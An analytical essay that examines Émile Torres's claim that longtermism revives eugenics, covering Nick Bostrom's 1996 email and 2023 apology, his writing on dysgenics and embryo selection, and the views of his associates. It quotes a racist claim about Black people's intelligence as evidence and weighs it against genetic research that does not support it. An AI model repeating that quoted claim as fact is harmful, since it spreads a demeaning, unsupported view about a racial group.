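# Émile P. Torres's charge that longtermism revives eugenics, and the replies of Nick Bostrom's defenders

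## The 1996 email, the 2023 apology and Torres's charge

In January 2023 the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in Truthdig, an online magazine, that longtermism continues the eugenics movement. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. Torres started from a 1996 email to an internet mailing list in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Defenders of Bostrom and of longtermism replied that such arguments discredit ideas by pointing to the people and history associated with them.

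Longtermists took much of their framework from Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and introduced the concept of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future potential. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Bostrom is also a prominent transhumanist who thinks people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human abilities and lifespans. Torres identified as a longtermist until about 2019 and attended conferences on existential risk, but now regards longtermism as dangerous.

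Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by encouraging some births (positive eugenics) or preventing others (negative eugenics). Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and the movement peaked in the 1920s, with followers on both the left and the right. As Torres recounts in Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, California sterilized some 20,000 people against their will under a programme that began in 1909 and officially ended in 1979. The Nazis studied that programme and went on to sterilize more than 400,000 people. Philosophers today use the term liberal eugenics for parents' use of genetic screening, selection or engineering without state coercion.

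### The email and the apology

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student in London who occasionally posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. The list was discussing offensive styles of communication. According to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, Bostrom wrote that the more "counterintuitive and repugnant" a formulation was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites." He added that he liked that sentence and thought it was true.

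The rest of the email explains the example. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, quotes it at length. Bostrom wrote that most people would take him for a racist who disliked black people and thought it fair to treat them badly. He denied both. He said he meant that black people probably have a lower average IQ than "mankind in general", and that IQ is closely related to what people ordinarily call being smart. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about the facts. He then used the slur in a sentence that he presented as what most people would hear. He advised that such bluntness suited the list but could do a speaker "some personal damage" outside it.

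Torres came across the email in 2022 and wrote to everyone who had taken part in the exchange, one of whom confirmed it. Torres also contacted Anders Sandberg, a long-time collaborator of Bostrom's, who thought it was probably authentic and then apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom published the email before Torres did, in *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, and said he feared that somebody would use it in a smear campaign. He repudiated it "completely", called the slur repulsive, and said he had apologized within a day of sending it.

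The apology made matters worse. On 13 January Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, referring to both the email and the apology, rejected the email's language and "the views themselves". The university opened an investigation. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation of the EA movement, condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible" in its one-paragraph *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom’s email*, which opened with the principle that all people count equally. Several readers took the opening to mean that Bostrom thinks otherwise. The Centre later said that it had not meant this, that it had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists, and that the wording was sloppy.

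Torres's essay appeared on 23 January, two weeks after the apology, as the first part of the series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*. Later parts include a primer on the terms, a short history of eugenics, and a final instalment on TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group together. The debate on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, began before the essay came out, so most of what Bostrom's defenders wrote there addresses the email and the reaction to the apology, not Torres's argument about longtermism.

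Oxford finished its investigation on 10 August 2023. Bostrom has added an excerpt from the outcome to his apology, in which the university says it does not consider him a racist or think he holds racist views, and believes his apology was sincere. The investigators had more information than any outside reader. But the excerpt is short, Bostrom chose it, and it does not explain what the investigators would have counted as a racist view. His institute closed in April 2024, citing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, well before the email resurfaced.

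### What Torres infers

In the Truthdig essay *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids". Torres claims that the racist, xenophobic, classist and ableist attitudes of the old eugenicists run through the longtermist literature and community. They also claim that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would look much like what the eugenicists hoped for. The essay discusses the first claim, and Torres leaves the second to a later article.

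Torres's charge contains four inferences, which need different kinds of evidence. First, Torres infers what Bostrom believes now from the email and the way he apologized for it. Second, they infer something about the ethics of existential risk from his papers, above all a 2002 passage on "dysgenic" pressures. (Dysgenic, the opposite of eugenic, describes a supposed decline in a population's inherited traits.) Third, they infer the character of a movement from the opinions of people whom longtermists cite, admire or invite. Fourth, they infer that longtermism is itself a form of eugenics, based on the eugenicist ancestry of transhumanism, in particular the biologist Julian Huxley, and on what longtermists hope to bring about.

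Arguments like these risk two errors. Guilt by association is rejecting a claim because of who holds it or who associates with its holders. The genetic fallacy (nothing to do with genes) is judging a claim by its historical origin when that origin has no bearing on its truth. Inferring Bostrom's beliefs from his email commits neither error, because a person's own words are ordinary evidence of what that person thinks. The harder question is how much an old email and a guarded apology can show. Even if the inference succeeds, it would not refute longtermism, which could be right whatever Bostrom thinks about race. Torres partly grants this. Torres writes that the email was only background in their original draft, and accepts that someone can say something racist without being a racist, or be a racist and later change.

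### Three claims about intelligence

The quarrel over the apology conflates three claims: that average scores on intelligence tests differ between groups, that genes explain the difference, and that some people matter less than others. Someone who accepts that scores differ can still deny that genes explain why, and no finding about scores or genes entails that anyone matters less.

In the email Bostrom asserted a gap in average IQ and denied any ill will. He said nothing about genes. A critic of his made this point: the Forum writer titotal, in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, complained that the email had mentioned neither genetic differences nor eugenics, and that Bostrom, by bringing them into the apology, had filled the Forum and other sites with debate about race science. (Torres suggests in a footnote that he brought up eugenics because of the work they were then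 doing for Truthdig.)

In his apology, Bostrom wrote that the email "does not accurately represent my views, then or now". On its face, this covers everything in the email, including the sentence he had said he thought was true. The "then" is puzzling, because if he believed that sentence in 1996, the email did represent his views. Perhaps he meant that the email made him sound hateful when he was not, but he does not explain, and the slur is the only part he specifically rejects.

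In his apology, Bostrom addresses the gap in cognitive ability only indirectly. He calls it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He seems to accept that gaps exist and to blame the environment for at least part of them. He declines to say whether genes contribute. He says the question is outside his expertise and of no particular interest to him, and he leaves it to others to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role "in addition to environmental factors". He says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favours wide parental choice in genetic screening and some enhancement.

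Nothing in the apology suggests that Bostrom thinks some people matter less. He calls the inequality a "huge moral travesty" and lists charities he has given to, including GiveDirectly and the Black Health Alliance. Torres correctly objects that giving to people in poor countries does not prove that the giver is free of racism. The donations are still some evidence about whose welfare Bostrom cares about, and Torres offers none to the contrary.

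### Reading the silence

Torres holds that a good apology shows remorse and an understanding of why the words were wrong, and takes steps to put things right. By that standard, they find Bostrom's apology "passive in the extreme" and more about public relations than about the people he had insulted. Torres writes that it is "difficult to avoid the conclusion" that Bostrom still believes white people are more intelligent than black people, and that this is why he did not denounce the statement. A critic reached the same conclusion in the Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity*, written after the institute closed.

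This is an argument from silence, and it is as strong as our expectation that a person who had dropped the belief would have said so. That expectation is fairly reasonable, because Bostrom chose the topics himself, raised the question of genetics unprompted, and could have added a sentence saying that the evidence does not support a genetic explanation. But people with no settled opinion also stay silent, as do people who think it dishonest to give an opinion on a question they have not studied, a view common in Bostrom's circle.

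Torres also overstates what there was to retract. They describe the view that black people are less intelligent "for genetic reasons" as "exactly the view that Bostrom expressed in his email". In the follow-up, Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, they write that Bostrom apologized without retracting his claim that some racial groups might be less intelligent for genetic reasons. The email contains no claim about genetic causes. Bostrom may have had genes in mind in 1996, as many people who say such things do, but that is a guess. Torres can fairly say that Bostrom asserted a difference in intelligence in 1996 and left the genetic explanation open in 2023.

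At least one of Bostrom's defenders on the EA Forum interpreted his silence much as Torres did, but approved of it. In the first thread on the apology, *Nick Bostrom’s “Apology for an Old Email”*, this commenter wrote that Bostrom had apologized for his offensive wording "and nothing more", since there was nothing more to apologize for. Others in the thread thought the apology reasonable because, in their view, a community that cares about truth should let people say that they do not know. One critic found it insincere because Bostrom never explained why he had written the email or how his opinions had since changed.

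It is hard to tell how widely EAs shared any of these views, and the vote totals are little help. In the later *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology*, the moderators warned of an influx of new accounts and said that people with strong feelings about "human biodiversity" (a label for the belief in genetic differences between groups) sometimes vote in large numbers wherever the subject comes up.

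The most careful defence in that thread came from an anonymous commenter, who separated the email's manner from its content. The commenter called the manner needlessly offensive and wanted a fuller apology for it. In the content, the commenter found a belief about average IQ and a theory that it is praiseworthy to get people used to uncomfortable ideas by stating them bluntly. The commenter thought the theory was misguided, but that Bostrom seemed to have moved away from it. As for the belief, the commenter argued that mainstream psychologists held it at the time and that trusting experts does not reflect badly on anyone's character.

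Another participant replied that this leaves out the word "like". Bostrom had said that he liked the sentence, and that its repugnance was part of the appeal. The participant also asked where he had explained why such formulations no longer appeal to him, and nobody could point to an explanation in the apology. I think the reply is right about 1996, and it rules out the kindest reading of the email, that he was passing on bad news. It tells us less about Bostrom today. A few commenters attributed his pleasure in the sentence to a young philosopher's taste for paradox, or to neurodivergence. Others, one of them autistic, answered that the email shows he knew exactly which taboo he was breaking.

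The sentence also fails Bostrom's own test, that a repugnant formulation should at least be logically correct. A gap between two averages does not make "Blacks are more stupid than whites" correct, because the sentence doesn't mention averages and is easily heard as a claim about everyone. The Forum post *Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email* argues that blunt sentences of this form about whole groups very rarely gain anything, even in purely epistemic terms.

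### What the psychologists found in 1996, and what geneticists say now

Bostrom's defenders rely on a February 1996 report by a task force of eleven researchers. The American Psychological Association had appointed them after the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and class by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. The task force's findings on average scores support the defenders. It put the mean for African Americans about 15 points, or one standard deviation, below that of white Americans, and found that bias in the content or administration of the tests did not explain the gap. It also thought the gap might be closing, because several studies of children since 1980 had found a difference of less than 10 points.

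But the task force was describing Americans, while Bostrom had compared black people with "mankind in general", and none of its findings support so broad a claim. Its members also cautioned that tests do not sample every form of intelligence, and that the spread of scores within any group is always wider than the difference between any two groups' averages.

The task force was blunter about causes than some of the defenders acknowledged. A psychology professor on the Forum wrote that it had affirmed most of *The Bell Curve*'s key claims while leaving the reasons for group differences unclear. This is accurate, but it omits the task force's finding that the little direct evidence on the genetic hypothesis failed to support it. One study compared the children of black and white American soldiers in Germany after the Second World War and found no difference in mean scores. Others used blood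 groups to estimate how much African ancestry black Americans had, and found no significant correlation with IQ. The environmental explanations had little direct support either, and the task force concluded that no one knew what caused the gap.

It also dealt with the most tempting argument, that genes must contribute to differences in test scores between groups because they clearly contribute to differences between individuals. This does not follow, because heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and its range of environments, that is associated with genetic variation. If a farmer sows half a handful of genetically mixed seed in a fertilized field and half in a poor one, genes may explain why some plants grow taller than others in the same field, but the difference between the fields is due entirely to soil.

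Three decades of genetic research have not supported the hypothesis. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, state that there is no scientific evidence of substantial genetic differences in intelligence between races. About 93 per cent of human genetic variation lies within populations, and only about 4 per cent lies between continents. No one has found genes that have a large effect on intelligence and differ in frequency between socially defined races. If many genes of tiny effect are involved instead, chance would have had to shift a long run of them in the same direction in one population and not in others, and the probability of that is close to zero. Lala and Feldman consider differences in factors such as schooling, nutrition and health the most plausible explanation of the gap, and point out that average IQ in the United States rose by 18 points between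 1947 and 2002, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

Comparing DNA cannot settle the matter with present methods, according to Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*. Two populations can differ in how common many gene variants are without differing in their average genetic value for a trait, because one has more of the trait-raising variants at some places in the genome and fewer at others. Correlating a trait with ancestry doesn't isolate the effect of genes, because ancestry is also correlated with poverty, racism and access to healthcare. Polygenic scores, which add up the effects of known variants, predict worse the further people's ancestry is from that of the population used to build them. Lala and Feldman cite a score for educational attainment that explained 11 to 13 per cent of the variation among people of European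 ancestry but 1.6 per cent among African Americans.

None of this proves that the average genetic difference is exactly zero, and Kleman and colleagues do not say that it is. A defender can therefore still argue that "I don't know" was an honest answer for a philosopher to give in 2023. But the evidence allowed a more informative answer. "Nobody has good evidence for it" would have been just as honest, and would have removed most of what Torres could use against Bostrom.

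Bostrom probably still accepts that average test scores differ between racial groups, as psychologists did in 1996. He may also believe that genes explain the difference, but neither the email nor the apology says so. The published excerpt from Oxford's investigation, which may be weak evidence, indicates that the investigators did not think he held racist views. His silence alone is too weak to support Torres's conclusion, but Torres does not rely on it alone. The first evidence they cite in support is Bostrom's work on intelligence and fertility, which he began publishing six years after the email.

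## What Bostrom published on intelligence, fertility and genetic selection

Torres's case against the ethics of existential risk starts from a short passage in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced the concept. The paper divides such risks into four classes. A bang is a sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life. In a crunch, people survive but can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with far greater abilities and lifespans than ours. A shriek is a posthuman society that achieves only a narrow range of what is desirable, and a whimper is a posthuman civilization that gradually loses what we value.

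The passage on "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are Bostrom's) is the third of five entries under crunches. The others are the exhaustion of natural resources, a world government that stops progress, "technological arrest", in which the technology proves too difficult, and a catch-all for the unforeseen. At the end of the list, Bostrom wrote that a crunch seemed much less probable than a bang and should not "play a dominant role in our thinking at this point". He would look more closely at crunches only if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

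### The worry and Bostrom's reasons for setting it aside

Bostrom says that an advanced society might need a large enough share of intellectually talented people. He adds that in some places people of greater intellectual achievement seem to have fewer children. If that went on for long enough, he writes, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which he names *homo philoprogenitus* (lover of many offspring). He assumes, without stating it, that genes account for some of the differences in achievement, since otherwise these differences in fertility would not change the gene pool.

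Bostrom then argued that this was unlikely to matter. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect, though he added that nobody had settled whether it reflected real gains in important abilities. He expected that genetic engineering would soon let parents give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and longevity. In any case, he wrote, natural evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue "moot" before it had any significant effect.

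The rise in scores does not rule out a genetic decline, because better schooling and nutrition can raise scores even while genetic change pushes them down. But forecasts of falling scores have done badly. Van Court and Bean (1985), in *Intelligence and Fertility in the United States*, recount that in the 1930s the psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted a loss of 1 to 1.5 IQ points per decade. When researchers tested all of Scotland's 11-year-olds in 1932 and again in 1947, the average rose by 2.3 points. Cattell himself found a rise of 1.2 points in his follow-up in England.

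### What Torres quotes

In the Truthdig essay, Torres quotes two of the passage's eight sentences, the ones about the negative correlation and the less brainy species. They leave out all of Bostrom's reasons for setting the worry aside, and they don't mention that he thought crunches improbable. The closest they come is a later remark likening his claim to a blogger's view that "dysgenics is real", though slow. This selective quotation hides Bostrom's conclusion that the idea he had raised would probably never matter. Someone who read only the essay would think he feared a decline in human intelligence.

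Torres also finds a racial meaning in the passage. Bostrom does not explain what he means by "in some places", and Torres writes that it is "not hard to see a 'racial' link", because white people at the time tended to have fewer children than other groups, in the United States and worldwide. But Bostrom mentions no race, and achievement can correlate with fertility within any population. The racial reading depends on assuming that Bostrom had in mind a difference in intelligence between races, as he did in the 1996 email. Torres offers the passage as evidence that Bostrom still held the email's view, but this is circular, because the racial reading already relies on the email.

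Some effective altruists have defended Bostrom by arguing that a survey of existential risks should spend a little time on the implausible ones. That defense would be more convincing if he had listed every risk. He left supervolcanoes, supernovae and a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He also wrote that the order of his lists roughly reflects probability, and he put dysgenic decline ahead of technological arrest, which is odd because he expects other events to overtake dysgenic decline. He gives two references for the Flynn effect but none for the correlation between achievement and fertility.

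Torres could have made a better argument from the sentences they left out. Bostrom is not worried about dysgenic decline, partly because he expects that parents will be able to select genes for intelligence. He does not object to the old eugenicists' hope for a population with better genes for intelligence, and he expects technology and parental choice to bring it about. He does not suggest that anyone should have fewer children, let alone recommend the sterilizations and immigration restrictions that, as Torres points out, fears of dysgenic decline once motivated. Whether his view counts as eugenics is a separate question, but there is a continuity of aim, and Torres needed to quote the whole passage to show it.

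### A footnote in "The Wisdom of Nature"

Torres argues that Bostrom repeated the claim in a "2017 book chapter" with Anders Sandberg, where they wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". The 2017 text is a reprint of *The Wisdom of Nature*, which Bostrom and Sandberg first published in 2008 in the Oxford collection *Human Enhancement*, though some catalogues date the collection to 2009. They therefore published the sentence six or seven years after the existential-risk paper, rather than fifteen, although they kept it in the reprint.

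The chapter is about when it is sensible to try to improve on evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg propose asking, of any supposed enhancement to the human body, why we have not already evolved to have it. They call this test the "evolutionary optimality challenge". One acceptable answer is that conditions have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Another is that evolution could not produce the change, as with a titanium skeleton. A third, which they call value discordance, is that we value something that does not help us leave descendants, such as contraception.

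The sentence about IQ is in a footnote to a remark that general cognitive ability may have been an advantage in our evolutionary past. Bostrom and Sandberg go on to write, in a sentence Torres does not quote, that the correlation "might be an example of value discordance". That is, people may want intelligence even if it doesn't lead to more children, and in that case the fact that evolution hasn't produced more of it is no reason to avoid enhancing it. They say nothing there about the population getting worse or about who should have children.

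They cite three papers for the correlation. Torres describes only the one by Van Court and Bean, and presents race as central to it. Van Court and Bean analysed national survey data on 6,021 Americans born between the 1890s and 1964, using a ten-question vocabulary test as a stand-in for intelligence. In all 15 birth cohorts, people with higher scores tended to have fewer children. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to −0.24, and the strongest accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in family size.

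Torres's quotations from the paper are accurate. Van Court and Bean write that "nonwhites average more children and lower test scores", and in their summary they attribute earlier, less negative findings partly to samples that left nonwhites out. But they add, in the same sentence Torres quotes, that nonwhites made up only 11 per cent of the sample, and shortly before that they report that excluding nonwhites made a "negligible" difference overall. Among whites alone, the correlation was negative in 14 of the 15 cohorts and zero in the other. The exclusion made a visible difference mainly for people born between 1925 and 1929, for whom the correlation went from −0.10 to zero. The general finding does not depend on race, and another of the three cited papers concerns Japan and Sweden.

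The evidence has more ordinary weaknesses. Meisenberg (2010) points out that most women in the 1978 study, the oldest of the three, had not finished having children, and the same is true of Van Court and Bean's younger cohorts. Retherford and Sewell, who followed Wisconsin high-school students, found that IQ affected family size almost entirely through education. This suggests that long schooling, more than intelligence itself, leads people to have smaller families.

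Torres overlooked a passage in the chapter that would have supported their charge better. Bostrom and Sandberg report a hypothesis that people who carry one copy of the gene for certain inherited diseases are more intelligent, and that this explains high IQ scores among Ashkenazi Jews. They present it as unproven, but add that if it is right, genetic screening to produce more carriers would be a viable form of cognitive enhancement. Reporting a hypothesis does not mean endorsing it, but this one is a genetic explanation of a difference in average IQ between ethnic groups, and Bostrom said in his 2023 apology that he had no particular interest in that kind of question.

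*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a revised version of the chapter written before the email resurfaced, omits both the footnote on fertility and the passage on Ashkenazi Jews. The revision shortens the whole chapter, so these cuts may mean little. It also adds a reference to a review co-written by J. Philippe Rushton, a psychologist notorious for arguing that races differ genetically in intelligence, but cites it only for a correlation between brain size and cognitive capacity in humans generally.

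### How long a 15-point fall would take

When Bostrom claimed in 2002 that evolution is too slow to matter, he had no measurements to support the claim. Geneticists have since produced some using polygenic scores. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* examined these scores for 33 traits in 409,629 people of European descent in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Several average scores rose or fell by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births.

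If one of the falling scores measured intelligence perfectly, the loss over 30 years would be 0.05 standard deviations. A standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so that is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points, or 0.25 points per decade. At that rate, a fall of 15 points would take 600 years.

No score is that good. If a score explained 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, about as much as Lala and Feldman's example did for educational attainment, its correlation with IQ would be √0.12, or about 0.35. The same shift would predict a loss of only 0.26 points in 30 years, and a 15-point fall would take about 1,700 years. But the genetic variants that the score misses may be changing too. If genes account for half the variation in IQ and selection affects all of them alike, the loss would be 0.05 × 15 × 0.5 ÷ 0.35, or roughly 1.1 points in 30 years, and a 15-point fall would take about 420 years.

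Meisenberg used American survey data instead of DNA and estimated a loss of about 0.8 IQ points per generation. At that rate, a 15-point decline would take about 560 years if a generation lasts 30 years.

| Basis | IQ points lost per decade | Years for a 15-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cattell's forecast from the 1930s | 1 to 1.5 | 100 to 150 |
| British shift, if the score measured IQ perfectly | 0.25 | 600 |
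| British shift, counting only what the score predicts | 0.09 | 1,700 |
| British shift, scaled up to all relevant genes | 0.36 | 420 |
| Meisenberg's survey estimate | 0.27 | 560 |

Average American IQ rose by 3.3 points per decade in the post-war period, about nine times as fast as the fastest decline in the modern estimates.

One reason to take the worry seriously is that Bostrom was writing about the share of talented people, and a small change in an average has a larger effect at the extremes. At 0.25 points per decade, the average would fall by 2.5 points in a century, and the share of people with an IQ above 130 would fall from 2.3 to 1.5 per cent if scores follow a bell curve and nothing else changes. But Bostrom argued that a great deal else will change in that time.

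Any such projection also assumes that the same kinds of people will keep having more children for centuries, and the record so far is erratic. The Institute for Family Studies' *Are We Headed Towards Idiocracy* reports that almost all of the genetic decline in the United States occurred among people born before 1950. It describes the British decline as extremely small and Iceland's as larger and persistent. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women. Over a much longer period, genetic variants that now predict more schooling became more common in Europe and western Asia, according to *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, so Iceland's twentieth-century trend was a reversal. The researchers warn that it is hard to know what selection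 was acting on in societies that had no schools.

Even the British shift may not be due to differences in fertility. Emigration could have produced it, as could a difference between the study's older and younger volunteers. The figures in the table are rough orders of magnitude for a process that may not continue. They support Bostrom's judgement that the process is too slow to matter, which makes it harder to see why he put it on a list of existential risks.

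### Embryo selection and the 130 points

Torres also cites Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper, *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, for the claim that repeated embryo selection could raise IQ by up to 130 points. In it, they examined what would happen if parents using in vitro fertilization could test their embryos' DNA and implant the one with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. They expected this on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects on society over the next 50 years, though large effects could build up over several generations.

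*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a later cost-benefit analysis based on the methods of 2016–17, estimates that parents could gain at most 9 IQ points by choosing the best of ten embryos. This figure can be reconstructed by assuming that common genetic variants explain a third of the variation in intelligence scores. A perfect predictor built from those variants would have a standard deviation of √0.33 × 15, or 8.6 points, in the general population. Embryos from the same parents have about half the variance, which lowers the standard deviation to 6.1 points. The best of ten random draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is a little over 9 points.

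A predictor that explained 12 per cent of the variation would yield less than 6 points by the same calculation. The real gain would probably be smaller, because these scores partly reflect family background, which embryos from the same parents share. Parents would also need ten viable embryos to choose from, and many would have fewer.

The figure of 130 points comes from a different procedure. A laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryo instead of implanting it, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. This would continue for ten "generations", with no child born until the end. The total is 13 points a round for ten rounds, with no allowance for diminishing returns. Torres describes the procedure correctly and keeps the words "up to", but doesn't mention that it depended on whether eggs and sperm made from stem cells would work in humans.

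The figure of 130 points may also mean little. It is nearly nine standard deviations, and would take a person of average intelligence to an IQ of 230. IQ ranks people against one another, and there is nobody to rank such a person against. Geneticists estimate the effects of variants from people within the normal range, and have no evidence that those effects would keep adding up so far outside it.

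Bostrom's ethics of existential risk does not depend on any of these claims about IQ and fertility, including those about dysgenic pressures. In the 2002 paper he argues that an existential disaster would be so bad that even a 1 per cent chance of one would deserve very serious attention, and he proposes as a rule of thumb that we maximize the probability of avoiding one. None of his policy recommendations concerns who has children.

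Bostrom names intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance as technologies that could reduce many different risks, and he sees a strong case for pursuing all three "as vigorously as possible". He does not specify genetic methods in that passage, but he had already written that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes for intellectual capacity. The view that making people more intelligent is a way to protect humanity's future is closer to what Torres alleges than anything in the two sentences Torres quotes.

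## What the views of associates show about a movement

Torres devotes much of the Truthdig essay to people other than Bostrom, and infers from their opinions what longtermists in general are like. Early on, Torres writes that the attitudes of the old eugenicists are "found all over the longtermist literature and community". At the end, Torres is more careful, granting that some effective altruists and longtermists do not hold such views and claiming only that some of the community's most influential and respected members have "expressed, promoted or at least tolerated" them.

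The careful version is much easier to defend, partly because "tolerated" covers so much. Almost everyone tolerates objectionable opinions in some of their colleagues. So it matters how many of Torres's examples involve people expressing or promoting such views rather than only tolerating them.

### From a person's own words to silence

People's own statements are the best evidence of their views, and Torres's best example is Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read and admire. In a leaked email, Alexander wrote that "human biodiversity" was "probably partially correct", and asked the recipient never to tell anyone. He has since said something similar in public. In 2024 David Thorstad, a philosopher whose blog criticizes effective altruism, wrote a post about Alexander's record. Readers argued over it on the EA Forum under a link post, Gaensbauer's *Human Biodiversity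 (Part 4)* (2024). One reader, David Mathers, pointed out that Alexander had assigned "moderate probability" to some of these views in a book review. Mathers thought that nobody who had read Alexander closely could believe he rejects them.

Torres's examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the rationalist community, are weaker. In 2012 someone asked him how he would design a eugenics programme and told him to be creative. He answered with ten steps, which began with buying three textbooks on animal breeding and included cash bonuses for parents whose children seemed likely to benefit society. Torres concedes that this was a fictional exercise but uses it to show how comfortable the community is with the subject. It does show that Yudkowsky himself was. Torres also cites a 2019 tweet in which Yudkowsky worried that IQs were falling in Norway. But in that tweet he rejected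 the explanation an old-fashioned eugenicist would have offered first, writing that the decline appeared within families and so was not due to "immigration or dysgenic reproduction".

Peter Singer, a leading effective altruist, wrote with a co-author in 1985 that some infants with severe disabilities should be killed. Torres calls this "eugenics of the darkest sort". Many people find the view appalling, but Singer argues from the welfare of the child and the burden on others, and does not propose to improve a population's inherited traits. Torres also says that Singer now seems to think longtermism could be dangerous, so his views are weak evidence of what longtermists believe. The economist Robin Hanson, another of Torres's examples, used the phrase "elite ethnicities" to refer to Jewish people. In the words Torres quotes, Hanson discusses how many billionaires and prizewinners are Jewish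 and offers no genetic explanation.

Citing a book ties someone to its author's views less closely than stating those views does. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures from *The Bell Curve* on how IQ relates to poverty, crime, dropping out of school and births outside marriage. Those figures concern differences between individuals, and someone can accept them while rejecting what Charles Murray, the book's surviving author, says about race, though a reader may fairly ask why they relied on that book. Torres, who finds the "fingerprints" of Murray's work all over the community, nevertheless counts the citation as one of them.

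Many of the remaining links are through Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who has defended Murray. Harris has said that, because populations differ genetically, it would be a miracle if they all had the same average IQ. Torres reports in a footnote that Harris also said there was no argument for discrimination, and replies that this does not make the view less racist. But Harris is not one of the movement's thinkers, so Torres has to connect him to it.

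One connection is Harris's blurb for *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill. On its own, the blurb shows only what Harris thinks of MacAskill. Torres adds that MacAskill requested it, and that when Torres asked him why during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone quickly deleted the question. If MacAskill did request it, he was willing to be publicly associated with Harris, probably because Harris has a large audience. This is some evidence that MacAskill tolerates Harris's views, but hardly any that he shares them.

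Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar of existential risk, went further. In a passage that Torres translates, he wrote that people who had long taken Murray for a racist owed it to him to listen to Harris's interview and find out "what a wise and sane person he really is". Häggström endorses Murray's character in the passage but does not say which of Murray's claims he accepts, if any.

Torres also lists occasions when Harris appeared with leading longtermists. One was a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on AI safety, but Harris did not interview Murray until 2017, so the people who met Harris at the conference could not have been overlooking the interview. Torres's better example is that MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord all went on Harris's podcast after he had promoted Murray there.

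Torres also argues from silence. They write that, to their knowledge, no leading longtermist has publicly objected to what Harris said about race, and that nobody in the community complained about Singer's view of disabled infants ("not a peep"). People rarely issue statements about the opinions of everyone who has interviewed them, so this silence means little. Some did object to Bostrom's opinion. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his email on 12 January 2023, eleven days before Torres's essay appeared, but Torres does not mention the condemnation.

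Alexander expressed a belief in genetic differences between groups, Häggström praised Murray, and several prominent longtermists were happy to appear with Harris. These examples support the careful version of the conclusion, but they do not show that such attitudes are found "all over" the community.

### What Adelstein and Brennan object to

The two best-known replies to this way of arguing came after the Truthdig essay and respond to other texts. Matthew Adelstein, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, wrote *Against TESCREALISM* in response to a Twitter thread by Torres and a Washington Spectator article by Dave Troy. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk, criticizes Torres's writing about the TESCREAL movements in general and does not discuss eugenics. Both replies describe the error of guilt by association without using the phrase.

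Adelstein parodies Torres's argument by imagining a critic of democracy who invents a category called "Demotism", meaning rule in the name of the people, and puts democracy into it along with fascism and communism. The critic can then point out that Demotism has killed a great many people. This method would discredit any view, since anyone can draw up a group that contains their target and something terrible. Adelstein makes the same complaint about Torres's criticism of an effective altruist for having worked at an organisation funded by the investor Peter Thiel. By that logic, Adelstein replies, a donation from Thiel would make everyone at the Red Cross bad.

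Brennan is more generous to Torres. A medieval peasant who came to the United States, Brennan writes, would notice that Republicans and Democrats share assumptions they hardly notice themselves, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. A common name for people who argue from shared assumptions can therefore be useful. But Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs grouped under such a name holds all the others, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan adds that every sufficiently large social movement contains people who do evil things, which does not mean the movement recommends evil.

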